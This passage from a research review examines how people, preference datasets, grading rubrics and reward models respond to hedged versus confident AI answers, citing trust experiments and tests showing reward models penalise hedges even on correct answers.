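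The result with nine workers is also weaker evidence than it looks that hedges don't affect people's judgments, because the paper gives only the human judges' overall accuracy. If hedges made people stricter, they would reject more correct answers, which lowers accuracy, but also more incorrect ones, which raises it, and the two effects could partly cancel out. About 85% of the answers in the full collection were correct, so a large shift towards strictness would probably still have lowered overall accuracy, but a small one might not have.

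Raters also agreed least on hedged answers. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.68 for hedged answers, 0.74 for strengthened ones and 0.79 for plain ones. Perhaps raters differed over how to treat the hedges, but each group had three raters, so the gap may only reflect who was in each group.

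These raters gave a practical answer to the philosophers' dispute over how to judge "It might be Nouadhibou". When they were shown the right answer and asked whether such a reply was "correct", most seem to have graded the claim inside the hedge, that the answer is Nouadhibou. Beddor and Egan's participants tended to do the same when the listener in the story needed to know the fact.

### Telling right moves from wrong ones

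Khoo compared whether people would say "No" to a claim with whether they thought it was false. Among these experiments on AI, *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* is the closest to this. Its participants both rated whether an AI was right and said how they would respond to it.

The experiment used recordings of people and an AI solving puzzles together. The person could see the target pattern, and the AI could see the 24 available pieces, many of which looked alike. The person might ask for "the pink spiral piece" when two pieces fitted that description, and the AI had to pick one. It then reported what it had done, often by repeating the person's vague words.

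Participants read one of these conversations up to a message from the AI and imagined that they were the person giving instructions. They rated how likely it was that the AI had picked the intended piece and how confident it sounded, both from 0 to 100. They also chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or check, or give a more specific instruction. The 210 participants were divided at random among five conditions, with 41 to 43 people in each:

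- Generic: participants saw the AI's original message.
- Described: the researchers added a precise description of the piece that the AI had picked.
- Hedged: they added the description, and also put hedges on about half of the wrong moves.
- Self-hedged: they added the description, and put hedges on moves for which the AI's own measured uncertainty was high.
- Visible board: participants saw the original message and could also see the AI's board.

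| Condition | Rated likelihood of being right | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 77.6 | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| Described | 67.3 | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| Hedged | 56.1 | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| Self-hedged | 61.5 | 50.2% | 60.1% |
| Visible board | 53.7 | 30.1% | 64.8% |

When people saw only the generic messages, they accepted nearly four in five of both the right and the wrong moves, even though the AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

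Acceptance of wrong moves was 42 points lower in the hedged condition than in the generic condition, but the hedges account for only about half of that difference. The descriptions alone lowered it by 21 points, with almost no effect on acceptance of right moves. If the AI says it placed a blue spiral, a person who asked for a pink one can notice the mistake without a hedge. Compared with the described condition, the hedges lowered acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, a barely statistically significant difference, and acceptance of right moves by 5 points.

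Participants in the hedged condition told right moves from wrong ones better than those who saw only descriptions. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong moves was 37 points, compared with 21 for descriptions. But the researchers had used the answer key to place the hedges and never put one on a right move, so someone who distrusted every hedged message without thinking about the puzzle would also have seemed to tell them apart.

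In the self-hedged condition, the researchers chose which moves to hedge without the answer key. They asked the AI separately how likely each available piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its probabilities were widely spread. They set the threshold so that the AI would hedge about as often as it was wrong. But its uncertainty barely predicted which of these moves were wrong. Of the hedged moves, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves.

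People trusted the AI less in this condition but didn't get better at judging when it was right. Compared with the described condition, their acceptance rate was 7 percentage points lower for wrong moves and 18 points lower for right ones, so the gap between the two rates was 10 points instead of 21. That difference in the gap isn't statistically significant, so the result suggests that this condition didn't help, but it isn't firm evidence of harm.

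We can see why from the moves that the self-hedged AI flagged. The table compares people who saw these moves with a hedge and people who saw them with only the description.

| Moves flagged by the AI's own uncertainty | Rated likelihood of being right, without and with the hedge | Accepted, without and with the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong moves (29) | 61.5 → 51.9 | 57% → 41% |
| Right moves (13) | 81.9 → 59.3 | 87% → 49% |

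The hedge reduced trust at least as much when the AI was right. There were only 13 such moves, so the estimated size of the drop isn't reliable, but participants clearly weren't ignoring the needless hedges. They had little reason to, because a reader who can't check an answer can't tell an unnecessary warning from a useful one.

Participants who had other evidence could separate how sure the AI sounded from whether it was right. Those who saw the board rated the AI's confidence at 83, almost the same as in the generic condition, but its chance of being right at only 54. The workers with a reference answer could also check the claim itself, so for both groups the wording was much less useful as a clue to whether the AI was right.

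The experiment offers little sign that people reject hedged AI answers they believe to be right. Acceptance roughly followed the correctness ratings. For example, right moves with a needless hedge averaged a rating of 59 and were accepted 49% of the time. Wrong moves that the AI's uncertainty didn't flag averaged 61 and were accepted 56% of the time in the described condition, where nobody saw a hedge.

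This doesn't contradict Khoo's result, because his participants knew the facts. Here, not knowing the facts could make people both doubt a move and hesitate to accept it. Participants also had several ways of not accepting a move, and asking the AI to check its choice is much milder than saying "No". None of the experiments in this section asked raters both whether a hedged AI answer was false and whether they would reject it, so they don't show whether Khoo's gap appears in ratings of AI answers.

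### When less trust means better decisions

When an AI is usually wrong, general distrust can look like good judgement. The AI's moves were wrong 64% of the time, so a participant who accepted none of them would have made the right decision 64% of the time. By the same calculation, participants in the generic condition were right about 42% of the time and those in the hedged condition about 67%. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, accepting none of its moves would have been the right decision only 10% of the time.

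So the same drop in acceptance can raise people's accuracy in one experiment and lower it in another, depending on how often the AI is wrong and which answers are hedged. This may matter for an often-cited experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), which compared confident AI answers with answers that began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure". Later papers describe its results differently. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept the answers, but didn't improve their accuracy. Tao and colleagues cite the experiment, together with another, as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve accuracy. The lower acceptance fits the puzzle results.

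Doubting an AI's answer is most useful to people who have a better way to find the right one, as the players had in the trivia game by Zhou and colleagues. In a 2020 experiment that the puzzle paper summarises, an AI showed its confidence as a number, and people accepted its high-confidence recommendations more often. Their decisions still didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

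### Relying on an answer or looking it up

The AI agent in that game is called Marvin. The researchers chose countries whose capitals few people know, so that players would have to rely on Marvin's wording.

In the first version, 25 people each answered 106 questions. They saw only the opening words of Marvin's response, such as "I think it's...", and not the city it named. They relied on Marvin's answer 86% of the time when the opening was plain, 89% when it was strengthened and less than 10% when it was hedged.

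People therefore treated plain statements almost the same as statements that expressed certainty. An AI that never mentions doubt will sound sure of everything, including its guesses. This also fits the reader imagined earlier, who uses answers about Mauritania without checking them unless they are hedged.

The low figure for hedges measures how much players relied on the answers, not whether they judged them to be true. Checking an answer in the game takes one click, while a real user has to stop what they are doing and search. Players also saw only the opening words, and a full answer with reasons or details might have persuaded more of them.

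Zhou and colleagues then ran three scored versions, each with 25 new players and 50 rounds. Players now saw Marvin's full answer and learned after each round whether they had decided well. Half of the answers were wrong and named the country's largest city other than the capital, as with Nouadhibou in the Mauritania example.

In the "calibrated" version, Marvin used strengtheners only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones. Players learned this quickly. In the early rounds they relied on 94% of strengthened answers and 7% of hedged ones, and after 20 rounds on 99% and about 1%. Overall, 97% of their decisions were right.

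"Calibrated" has an unusual meaning here, because Marvin's "maybe" always came with a wrong answer. Players learned this pattern very well, but the result doesn't show how well people use hedges that only sometimes indicate an error. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring fifth of players to exclude people who weren't paying attention, which raises the average score.

Each of the other two versions departed from the code five times in the first 20 rounds, the overconfident Marvin by giving wrong answers with strengtheners and the underconfident Marvin by giving right answers with hedges. Both followed the code again for the last 30 rounds. The table shows how often players made the right decision.

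| Version | While Marvin was miscalibrated | After he became calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

A player who always relied on answers with strengtheners and always looked up hedged answers would have been right 75% of the time in the first 20 rounds of either version, and every time after that. Players who had met the underconfident Marvin soon came close to that accuracy. Those who had met the overconfident Marvin still made mistakes in about one in seven of the later rounds.

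False confidence did more lasting damage than needless doubt, and it also affected how players treated hedged answers. Players of the overconfident version relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, compared with 3% in the researchers' comparison group, even though every hedged answer in that version was wrong. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that misusing one kind of wording changes how people read the others. The scoring may also have contributed. Players lost a point when they relied on a confident wrong answer but only missed the chance to gain one when they looked up a hedged right answer, and people may remember losses better.

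The players could learn how well Marvin's hedges predicted whether he was right, because they saw 50 of his answers and found out whether each was correct. A rater who just compares pairs of answers gets no such feedback. If the answers come from several models, as in Hosking's experiments, a hedge may also mean different things in different answers.

### How differently people read the same hedge

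The average of less than 10% for hedged openings comes mostly from strong hedges, many of which combine "maybe" with "I'm not sure" or a similar phrase. In Zhou and colleagues' results for individual phrases, milder hedges scored much higher.

| Opening words | Players who relied on Marvin |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
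| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |

With 25 players, each person accounts for four percentage points, so small differences are not meaningful. But nearly three times as many people relied on "likely" as on "probable", though the two words are close to synonyms. A developer who chose between them for style could change whether users rely on an answer.

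The experiments on human speakers hardly tested "I think". Here, 11 of the 25 players relied on Marvin when it used the phrase, and 14 chose to look the answer up. The example answer "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott" therefore combines "I'm not sure", which makes almost everyone check, with a phrase that people respond to differently.

The split also affects preference data. If two raters compare "I think it's Nouakchott" with a plain answer, one may read the hedged answer as almost equally confident while the other reads it as a guess. Their choices could differ even if they agree on how much doubt a good answer should express.

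Tao and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale with their 50,000 confidence scores for hedged phrases. They first identified workers who followed the instructions consistently. Then, for each intended level of confidence, they kept only the scores within one standard deviation of these workers' average. This left 12,762 scores, about a quarter of the total. About two thirds would have remained if everyone had read the phrases as the reliable workers did and the scores had followed a bell curve.

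Carelessness explains some of this. The instructions said to give a zero to any reply that declines to answer, and some workers gave such replies 100. The phrases may also contribute, since language models wrote them to express levels such as "low" or "moderate" confidence, and a phrase could miss its intended level. Still, only 1,622 of the 10,000 phrases had three or more usable scores. Any list that assigns a single confidence level to a hedge depends heavily on whose scores were discarded.

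The language of the conversation matters too. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) adapted the trivia game for bilingual speakers, who each played in English and in one of French, German, Japanese or Mandarin. They again saw a question and the opening words of a response, and chose whether to rely on the response. Because the same people played in both languages, a difference between the languages can't be due to one group being more trusting than another.

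People relied on hedged responses significantly more in Japanese than in English. This is probably because Japanese speakers use phrases like "I think" and "maybe" more routinely, so the phrases are weaker evidence that the speaker is unsure and give listeners less reason to check the answer.

Models also hedge more in Japanese than in English. When prompted to include its level of confidence, GPT-4o used weak expressions of certainty in 59% of its Japanese answers and about 4% of its English ones. Japanese users therefore see far more warnings, but they also take each one less seriously, and Rathi and colleagues find that this cancels out the safety benefit of the extra hedging.

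Readers agree more about some expressions of certainty than others. Rathi and colleagues had three people in each language sort GPT-4o's expressions into weak, moderate and strong certainty. Agreement was modest, with kappa ranging from 0.26 for Mandarin to 0.45 for English. The raters largely agreed on which expressions were weak and disagreed most about where moderate ended and strong began. Similarly, in the English trivia game, nearly everyone looked up the answer after reading "I'm not sure, maybe it's", but people were divided over "I'm pretty sure". A model can therefore convey serious doubt in English fairly reliably, but it conveys partial confidence much less reliably.

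## What preference data and rating instructions show about hedges

People interpret the same hedge differently, and the raters who produce preference data often have little guidance on how much weight to give it. Researchers have searched these raters' choices for signs that they penalize answers for hedging.

### Counting hedges in chosen and rejected texts

Zhou and colleagues examined four public datasets used to train an open-source reward model: OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and its set of rated summaries, Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" dialogues, and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise. They flagged every text that contained a weakener or a strengthener, then compared the chosen texts with the rejected ones.

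| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Both differences are statistically significant but small. In 10,000 pairs, about 502 rejected texts and 447 chosen ones would contain a hedge. The second row surprised the researchers, who had expected raters to favour confident wording.

They also compared the kinds of wording in pairs. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. "9% less often" is ambiguous, but on any reading, raters chose the hedged text in 41 to 48 of every 100 comparisons with a plain one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the plain text therefore scores roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points higher.

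The counts point to a small bias against hedges and no bias for certainty. Zhou and colleagues draw the same conclusion, but strengthened texts also lost to plain ones, by the same 9%. Perhaps raters who want an answer dislike any remark about how sure the speaker is.

The three pairwise figures also don't fit a fixed penalty for each kind of wording. Plain texts lead strengthened ones by about 9%, and strengthened texts lead hedged ones by about 8%, so fixed penalties would put plain texts roughly 17% ahead of hedged ones, but the reported lead is 9%. Noise could explain the difference, or the texts in the three groups of pairs may differ in other ways.

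The method for finding hedges adds some uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues used a list of patterns for 105 weakeners and 76 strengtheners. They built it from AI answers to multiple-choice questions and refined it until it was over 90% accurate on those answers, but they warn that other material may need a different list. For example, if a summary says that a woman might leave her job, the doubt may be hers and not the summariser's. Such mistakes probably affect chosen and rejected texts alike, so they are more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one. The researchers count the fourth dataset as human data, though its name suggests that its labels don't come from people.

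Careful readers can disagree about what counts as a hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two authors scored AI answers for correctness and for the certainty of their wording. They agreed closely on correctness (a kappa of 0.853) but much less on certainty (0.498). After rereading their definitions and scoring certainty again, they agreed completely. Those definitions class "I think" as a hedge but put "likely" in the same middle category as a plain statement, so a count based on them would differ from one that also treated "likely" as a hedge.

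### Were the hedged answers worse?

The four datasets don't record whether a text was correct, and AI systems tend to hedge when they are wrong. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice exam questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the strengthened ones. Random guessing would have scored 25%. Raters may therefore have rejected hedged answers because they were worse, rather than because they were hedged.

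*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) compares hedged answers with plain ones. It groups the answers of two question-answering systems, built on the Qwen and Llama models, by the words each system used about its own knowledge.

| Wording | Right, Qwen system | Right, Llama system |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| No such wording | 58.7% | 61.1% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
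| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |

With strong hedges, these systems were right about half as often as with plain answers.

A rater who doesn't care about wording might always pick a right answer over a wrong one and toss a coin when both are right or both are wrong. If 30% of hedged answers and 60% of plain answers are right, she will pick the hedged answer in only 35% of comparisons. If she notices the difference between right and wrong a third of the time, and otherwise tosses a coin, she will pick it in 45%. That is within the range Zhou and colleagues found, so a dislike of errors could produce their whole result.

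This doesn't prove that it did. Many of the texts are summaries or conversations in which hedged and plain versions may not differ much in accuracy. Raters also miss many errors, as crowd workers did in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues. Still, these counts alone are not enough to establish a bias against hedging.

Asking the raters which answers they thought correct wouldn't fix the problem. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why raters disagree, cites earlier work in which people's judgments of correctness almost perfectly matched their judgments of overall quality. Those raters may have cared about little except correctness, or their overall impression of an answer may have influenced how correct they judged it to be, as Hosking and colleagues suspected of their own workers.

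A better design would start with answers already checked against a key. The researchers would write a plain and a hedged version of each answer, both making the same claim, and ask raters to choose between them. If raters prefer "It's Nouakchott" to "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott", they can't be reacting to a difference in accuracy. Pairs of wrong answers would show whether raters prefer the hedged version when the claim is false. With existing data, researchers could at least have fact-checkers find the pairs in which both answers are correct and repeat the count on those.

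In the puzzle experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, different participants judged the same moves with and without a hedge. On the 36 wrong moves that the researchers chose to hedge, the hedge cut acceptance from 59% to 34%. It also lowered ratings of the AI's confidence by 50 points and of its chance of being right by 17. Differences between the moves can't explain these drops. However, participants judged messages individually and never had to choose between a hedged version and a plain one.

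Zhou and colleagues mention that swapping the labels on some pairs might reduce overconfidence, but caution that it could introduce new biases. If hedged texts lost because they were less accurate, swapping their labels would teach models to prefer less accurate answers.

### Features that predict raters' choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a program to find features of responses, whereas Zhou and colleagues decided in advance to look for hedges. For each pair of responses, Movva, Milli and colleagues turned both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and took the difference. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such differences down into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. Finally, they estimated how well each feature predicts which response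 people preferred, after controlling for response length.

They applied this to seven datasets. These features come closest to hedging or its opposite:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10% |
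| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions, not uncertainty or neutrality | −8% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8% |

HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset that Zhou and colleagues also used. LMArena is a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. The change in win rate is the win rate of responses that have the feature minus the win rate of responses whose opponent has it, so −14% means the response with the feature wins about 43% of the time.

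These effects look larger than the one Zhou and colleagues found, but most of the negative ones, those in HH-RLHF and PRISM, concern responses that express doubt instead of answering. When Movva and colleagues reran the HH-RLHF analysis with different software for representing the texts, the closest matching feature was deflecting the question by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge. A rater who dislikes evasion could still have no objection to "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott", which expresses doubt but answers the question.

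In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, preferences for definitive answers may differ from preferences for assertive wording. Responses that gave a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing had a 9% higher win rate, while responses that used tentative wording instead of assertive statements had a 3% higher win rate. Only 7 of the 16 features passed the significance test, and tentative wording is almost certainly not among them, so it probably made no clear difference.

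Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. This reduces the effect of correctness on raters' choices, though accuracy could still matter in the remaining topics. Their results therefore concern advice, opinion and conversation far more than questions like the one about Mauritania. In HH-RLHF, the features recover only 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance, so much of what drives the choices there remains unexplained.

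They don't claim that any of these features causes raters' choices, but they point out that a model can learn a feature that merely accompanies the preferred answers. Raters who want helpful answers and reject evasive ones may therefore produce data from which a model learns to avoid all expressions of uncertainty, even if the raters don't object to uncertainty itself.

Movva and colleagues tried changing the labels for one feature. LMArena voters often preferred an unsafe response to a refusal, so the researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these choices. A reward model trained on the relabelled data became much better at recognising safe responses without getting worse elsewhere. The researchers could identify the pairs to reverse from the text alone, but doing the same for hedges would require knowing which hedged answers were correct.

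The newest figures come from *The State of HUMAINE*, a report by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. Participants in Britain and the United States talked to two anonymous models about whatever they liked and said which was better. The analysis covers about 49,000 votes on 51 models, up to June 2026. A language model scored each conversation on qualities such as flattery, length and whether the user achieved their goal. Better calibrated responses were slightly less likely to win. Each standard deviation of advantage had an odds ratio of 0.91, which lowers an even chance of winning to about 48%. The same advantage in achieving the user's goal raises it to about 56%, even after allowing for which model is stronger overall.

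This is the closest thing to evidence that people dislike *appropriate* hedging, but it relies on a language model's labels for which hedges were appropriate. The model had no answer key, so it may have labeled prose as well calibrated because it sounded careful.

Prolific also warns against simply asking raters why they chose as they did. It had a language model explain people's choices, turned the explanations into features such as "commits to a recommendation", and scored those features again without showing which response had won. Although the explanations had sounded convincing, adding the features made predictions slightly worse.

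### Hedging on contested topics

Raters might welcome hedging on questions that the facts don't settle. PRISM's organisers encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. In that dataset, definitive opinions lowered a response's win rate by 8%, and a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9%. But declining to express an opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14%. Movva and colleagues conclude that people want a model to engage with such topics in a balanced way.

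However, a response can set out the arguments for and against abortion without expressing doubt about any of them. Some researchers count this kind of balance as hedging. The grading prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026), which scores hedging from 1 to 5, includes opposing arguments in its definition, alongside caveats and statements of uncertainty. Under that definition, PRISM looks like evidence that people like hedging on contested topics. The definition used here is narrower and covers only words that mark doubt about a claim, so PRISM shows only that people dislike one-sided opinions. Their preference for balance may be mostly about tone, since failing to present both sides' arguments made no difference to the win rate.

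### Instructions that score the fit between confidence and correctness

So far, the raters have mostly given a single overall verdict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that when a response has both strengths and weaknesses, raters base their judgment on whichever quality stands out to them. A correct but hedged answer is one such response. The paper also warns that raters who share the same values may still disagree about what "honest" means. Detailed instructions can reduce this problem by specifying how much a hedge should raise or lower a rating.

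The most widely copied instructions come from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that Cui and colleagues built by having an AI judge score answers on several aspects, including honesty. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) reproduces the honesty rubric. The judge has to decide whether a model's confidence fits the correctness of its response, and a response with no expression of uncertainty counts as confident. The scores run from 1 to 5:

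- 5: correct and confident, or with minor errors that the response pinpoints as doubtful
- 4: correct but unconfident, or with subtle mistakes and only a vague expression of doubt
- 3: "I don't know", confident with minor errors, or unconfident with significant mistakes
- 2: unconfident and entirely wrong, or confident with major errors
- 1: confident and entirely wrong

When the question is the capital of Mauritania, "It's Nouakchott" scores 5 and its hedged version 4, while "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouadhibou" scores 2 and its plain version 1. Hedging lowers a right answer's score by one point and raises a wrong answer's by one. A model that admits it doesn't know scores higher than one that gives a hedged wrong answer. Fein and colleagues propose this order for a competent automated rater.

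But the rubric scores expressed doubt by whether the answer was correct, not by what the speaker knew. The student who correctly guesses Nouakchott gets full marks if she hides her doubt and loses a point if she admits it. A judge using the rubric would reward wording that tracks correctness over many answers, but can still penalise a speaker for being candid on any single one.

Developers have kept using this approach. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open models, includes an adapted version of the rubric, as does *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) borrows another part of the original method, in which a model is given a principle chosen at random from helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty before it answers. If the honesty principle makes models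 hedge more, some hedges in such data will reflect the instruction a model received and not how much it knew. That would weaken the link between hedging and error, which could make such datasets more useful for testing for a bias against hedges.

### Instructions that score only the answer

SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of short factual questions, uses an AI judge to compare each answer with a reference and mark it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its grading prompt allows hedging and guessing if the answer contains everything in the reference and nothing that contradicts it. A wrong statement counts as incorrect even if it begins with "although i'm not sure, i think". *SealQA* (2025) uses the same wording on hedges.

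The judge grades the claim and ignores the hedge, so both Nouakchott answers are correct and both Nouadhibou answers are incorrect. A partial answer can still count as not attempted. For example, when the question is who Barack Obama's children are, a reply that names Malia but expresses uncertainty about the other daughter goes in that category.

Yeh and colleagues make the same choice more explicitly. Their prompt tells the judge to ignore linguistic cues and to treat even a random guess as an attempt. They want to measure accuracy separately from the confidence of the wording, and they couldn't compare the two properly if hedges affected the grade.

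Small changes to a grading prompt can change how a hedged answer is scored. In *Cortex* (2026), the judge marks an answer as not attempted if it says that it doesn't know, refuses, or is too vague to make a factual claim. "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott" names a city, so it should still count as correct. But the paper describes the not-attempted category as including "uncertainty", and a judge that followed that description would mark the same answer as not attempted. The judge may never see the hedge, though, because it receives a candidate answer extracted from the full response.

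### Medical criteria and published behaviour documents

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test models on health conversations, uses criteria written by 262 physicians. One of its themes is responding under uncertainty. The criteria distinguish between doubt that more information from the user could resolve, doubt that it could not resolve, and cases with little doubt. They treat accuracy and hedging separately. Hedging is judged against how uncertain the medical situation is, regardless of what the model knows. By that standard, a question about a capital city would involve little doubt, so a model could lose marks for hedging even if it was guessing.

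OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks five outcomes in its 2024 and 2025 versions. From best to worst, they are: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The UltraFeedback scores follow the same order, with "I don't know" in the middle. In both, the value of a hedge depends on whether the answer is right.

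Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated and shouldn't convey more or less confidence than it has. The document also lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious model. The four answers have no fixed order under this standard, because their ranking depends on how sure Claude is. A hedged answer is honest if Claude is unsure of the capital, whichever city it names, but misrepresents what Claude knows if it is sure.

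| Instructions | C | C+U | I+U | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback honesty rubric | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SimpleQA wording, as in *SealQA* | Correct | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| *Cortex*, if the judge counts doubt as no attempt | Correct | Not attempted | Not attempted | Incorrect |
| HealthBench approach, on a settled question | Accurate, no needless hedge | Accurate, needless hedge | Inaccurate, needless hedge | Inaccurate, no needless hedge |
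| OpenAI's Model Spec | 1st of 5 | 2nd | 4th | 5th |
| Anthropic's constitution | Depends on what the model knew | Depends | Depends | Depends |

None of these instructions directly measures reliance. The Anthropic standard is the hardest to apply because raters rarely know how sure the model was.

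## Tests of reward models and AI judges on hedged answers

Tests of reward models and AI judges can compare the same answer with and without a hedge, which most preference data doesn't allow. A researcher can submit "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott", compare the two ratings, and easily repeat this for thousands of questions.

### Scoring an opening without an answer

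Zhou and colleagues ran a rougher version of this test on a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The model was trained on the four datasets in which they counted hedges. It scored responses to questions about capital cities, with each response ending before it named a city, as in "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

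Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings means that the plain one should win more than 99% of comparisons. Yet in the training data, raters chose plain texts over hedged ones in only 52% to 59% of comparisons. One likely reason is that the test used responses that break off after openings such as "I think it's". A reward model fitted to complete texts could give these fragments almost any score.

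The reward model scored strengthened openings 3.21 points below plain ones, more than half the gap between plain and hedged openings, although Zhou and colleagues describe the model as biased towards certainty. Its scores also don't match people's trust, since players in the trivia game relied on plain and strengthened answers about equally often.

### Attaching a confidence score

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used complete answers and expressed confidence as a number. They started with RewardBench, a test set for reward models that pairs a better answer with a worse one. They added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10 after answering, then attached random ratings to the answers, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). For example, a short guide to detailing a car ends with "Confidence: 2."

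The main test covered the reward model ArmoRM and a version of the language model Tulu 2 trained directly on preference data, whose word probabilities can serve as scores. When the answers had no confidence ratings, both models usually scored the better answer higher. They picked the worse answer much more often when it had a high confidence rating and the better one had a low rating than without ratings. When the researchers compared two copies of the same answer, both models clearly favoured the copy with the high confidence rating, even if the answer was the worse one in its original pair.

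Both copies included a remark about confidence, so a bias against such remarks can't explain the preference for the high rating. That preference is appropriate for good answers but wrong for worse ones, where a reward model should give the copy with the low rating a higher score.

These models could often identify the better answer without ratings, yet a random number given as a rating changed many of their choices. The rating could still have looked like useful evidence to them, just as a hedge does to a reader who can't check the answer.

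Leng and colleagues also tested other reward models, and all of them were biased towards high ratings to some degree. The bias weakened but didn't disappear when the researchers removed the instruction and kept only the ratings. So the instruction accounts for some of the bias in the main test, and ordinary conversations don't usually include such an instruction.

### Ranking the four answers

Fein and colleagues tested verbal hedges on about 27,000 questions. They came from school mathematics (GSM8K), exams in 57 subjects (MMLU), a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench) and questions with believable wrong answers (PlausibleQA). For each question, the researchers wrote correct (C) and incorrect (I) answers in two forms, a plain one ("The answer is ...") and a hedged one, marked +U ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..."). A competent reward model should rank the four answers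 C ≥ C+U ≥ I+U ≥ I.

They tested the OpenAssistant reward model that Zhou and colleagues had used and four others, three from the Skywork series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. Those four were at or near the top of the leaderboard for RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test set. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are simple averages over the four question sets.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
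|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

All five reward models score well below 50% in the first column, where a competent model would score above 50%. They tend to give a plain wrong answer a higher score than the same answer with a hedge.

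Failure to identify wrong answers can't explain why hedged versions of them won as little as 5% of the time, though it may explain some of the reward models' preference for plain versions. A model that scores Nouadhibou as the correct capital, for example, should score the plain version higher. But adding the lost accuracy back to Skywork Llama's 46% gives about 73%, which is how often it scores the right answer above the wrong one when both are plain. If it had favoured hedges on the answers it could identify as wrong, hedged wrong answers would have won far more than 5% of the time.

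When two answers are identical except for the hedge, a hedging penalty of a hundredth of a point is enough to decide every comparison, so a win rate near 100% doesn't necessarily mean the penalty is large. Comparing a hedged right answer with a plain wrong one is more informative, because the wrong answer wins only if the penalty outweighs the credit for being right. Hedging the right answer cut accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, and three of the five models then chose the plain wrong answer more often than the hedged right one. In mathematics, Skywork Llama, the leader on RewardBench 2, chose the hedged right answer only 26.5% of the time.

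The OpenAssistant model lost the least accuracy, but its accuracy on plain answers was already no better than chance. It also scored a third of the hedged wrong answers above their plain versions, so its penalty for hedging is much less uniform on complete answers than the results on bare openings suggested.

Length probably doesn't explain the lower scores for hedged answers, because the hedge adds only seven words. In a separate test, the four newer models gave correct answers lower scores for being wordy, but those answers were about 300 words longer than the concise ones. The OpenAssistant model gives long answers higher scores, and it still penalised hedges.

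The one exception to the preference for plain wrong answers came on PlausibleQA, where the Allen Institute model scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time. It also treated right answers fairly sensibly, preferring the plain version 85% of the time when it had ranked the right answer above the wrong one, but only 24% of the time when it had ranked them the wrong way round. In mathematics, however, the same model preferred the plain version almost every time, whether or not it had ranked the answers correctly.

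### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the penalty without retraining the reward models. Before a reward model gives its score, it represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, called activations. Its last step turns this list into a single score. The repair changes the list just before that step:

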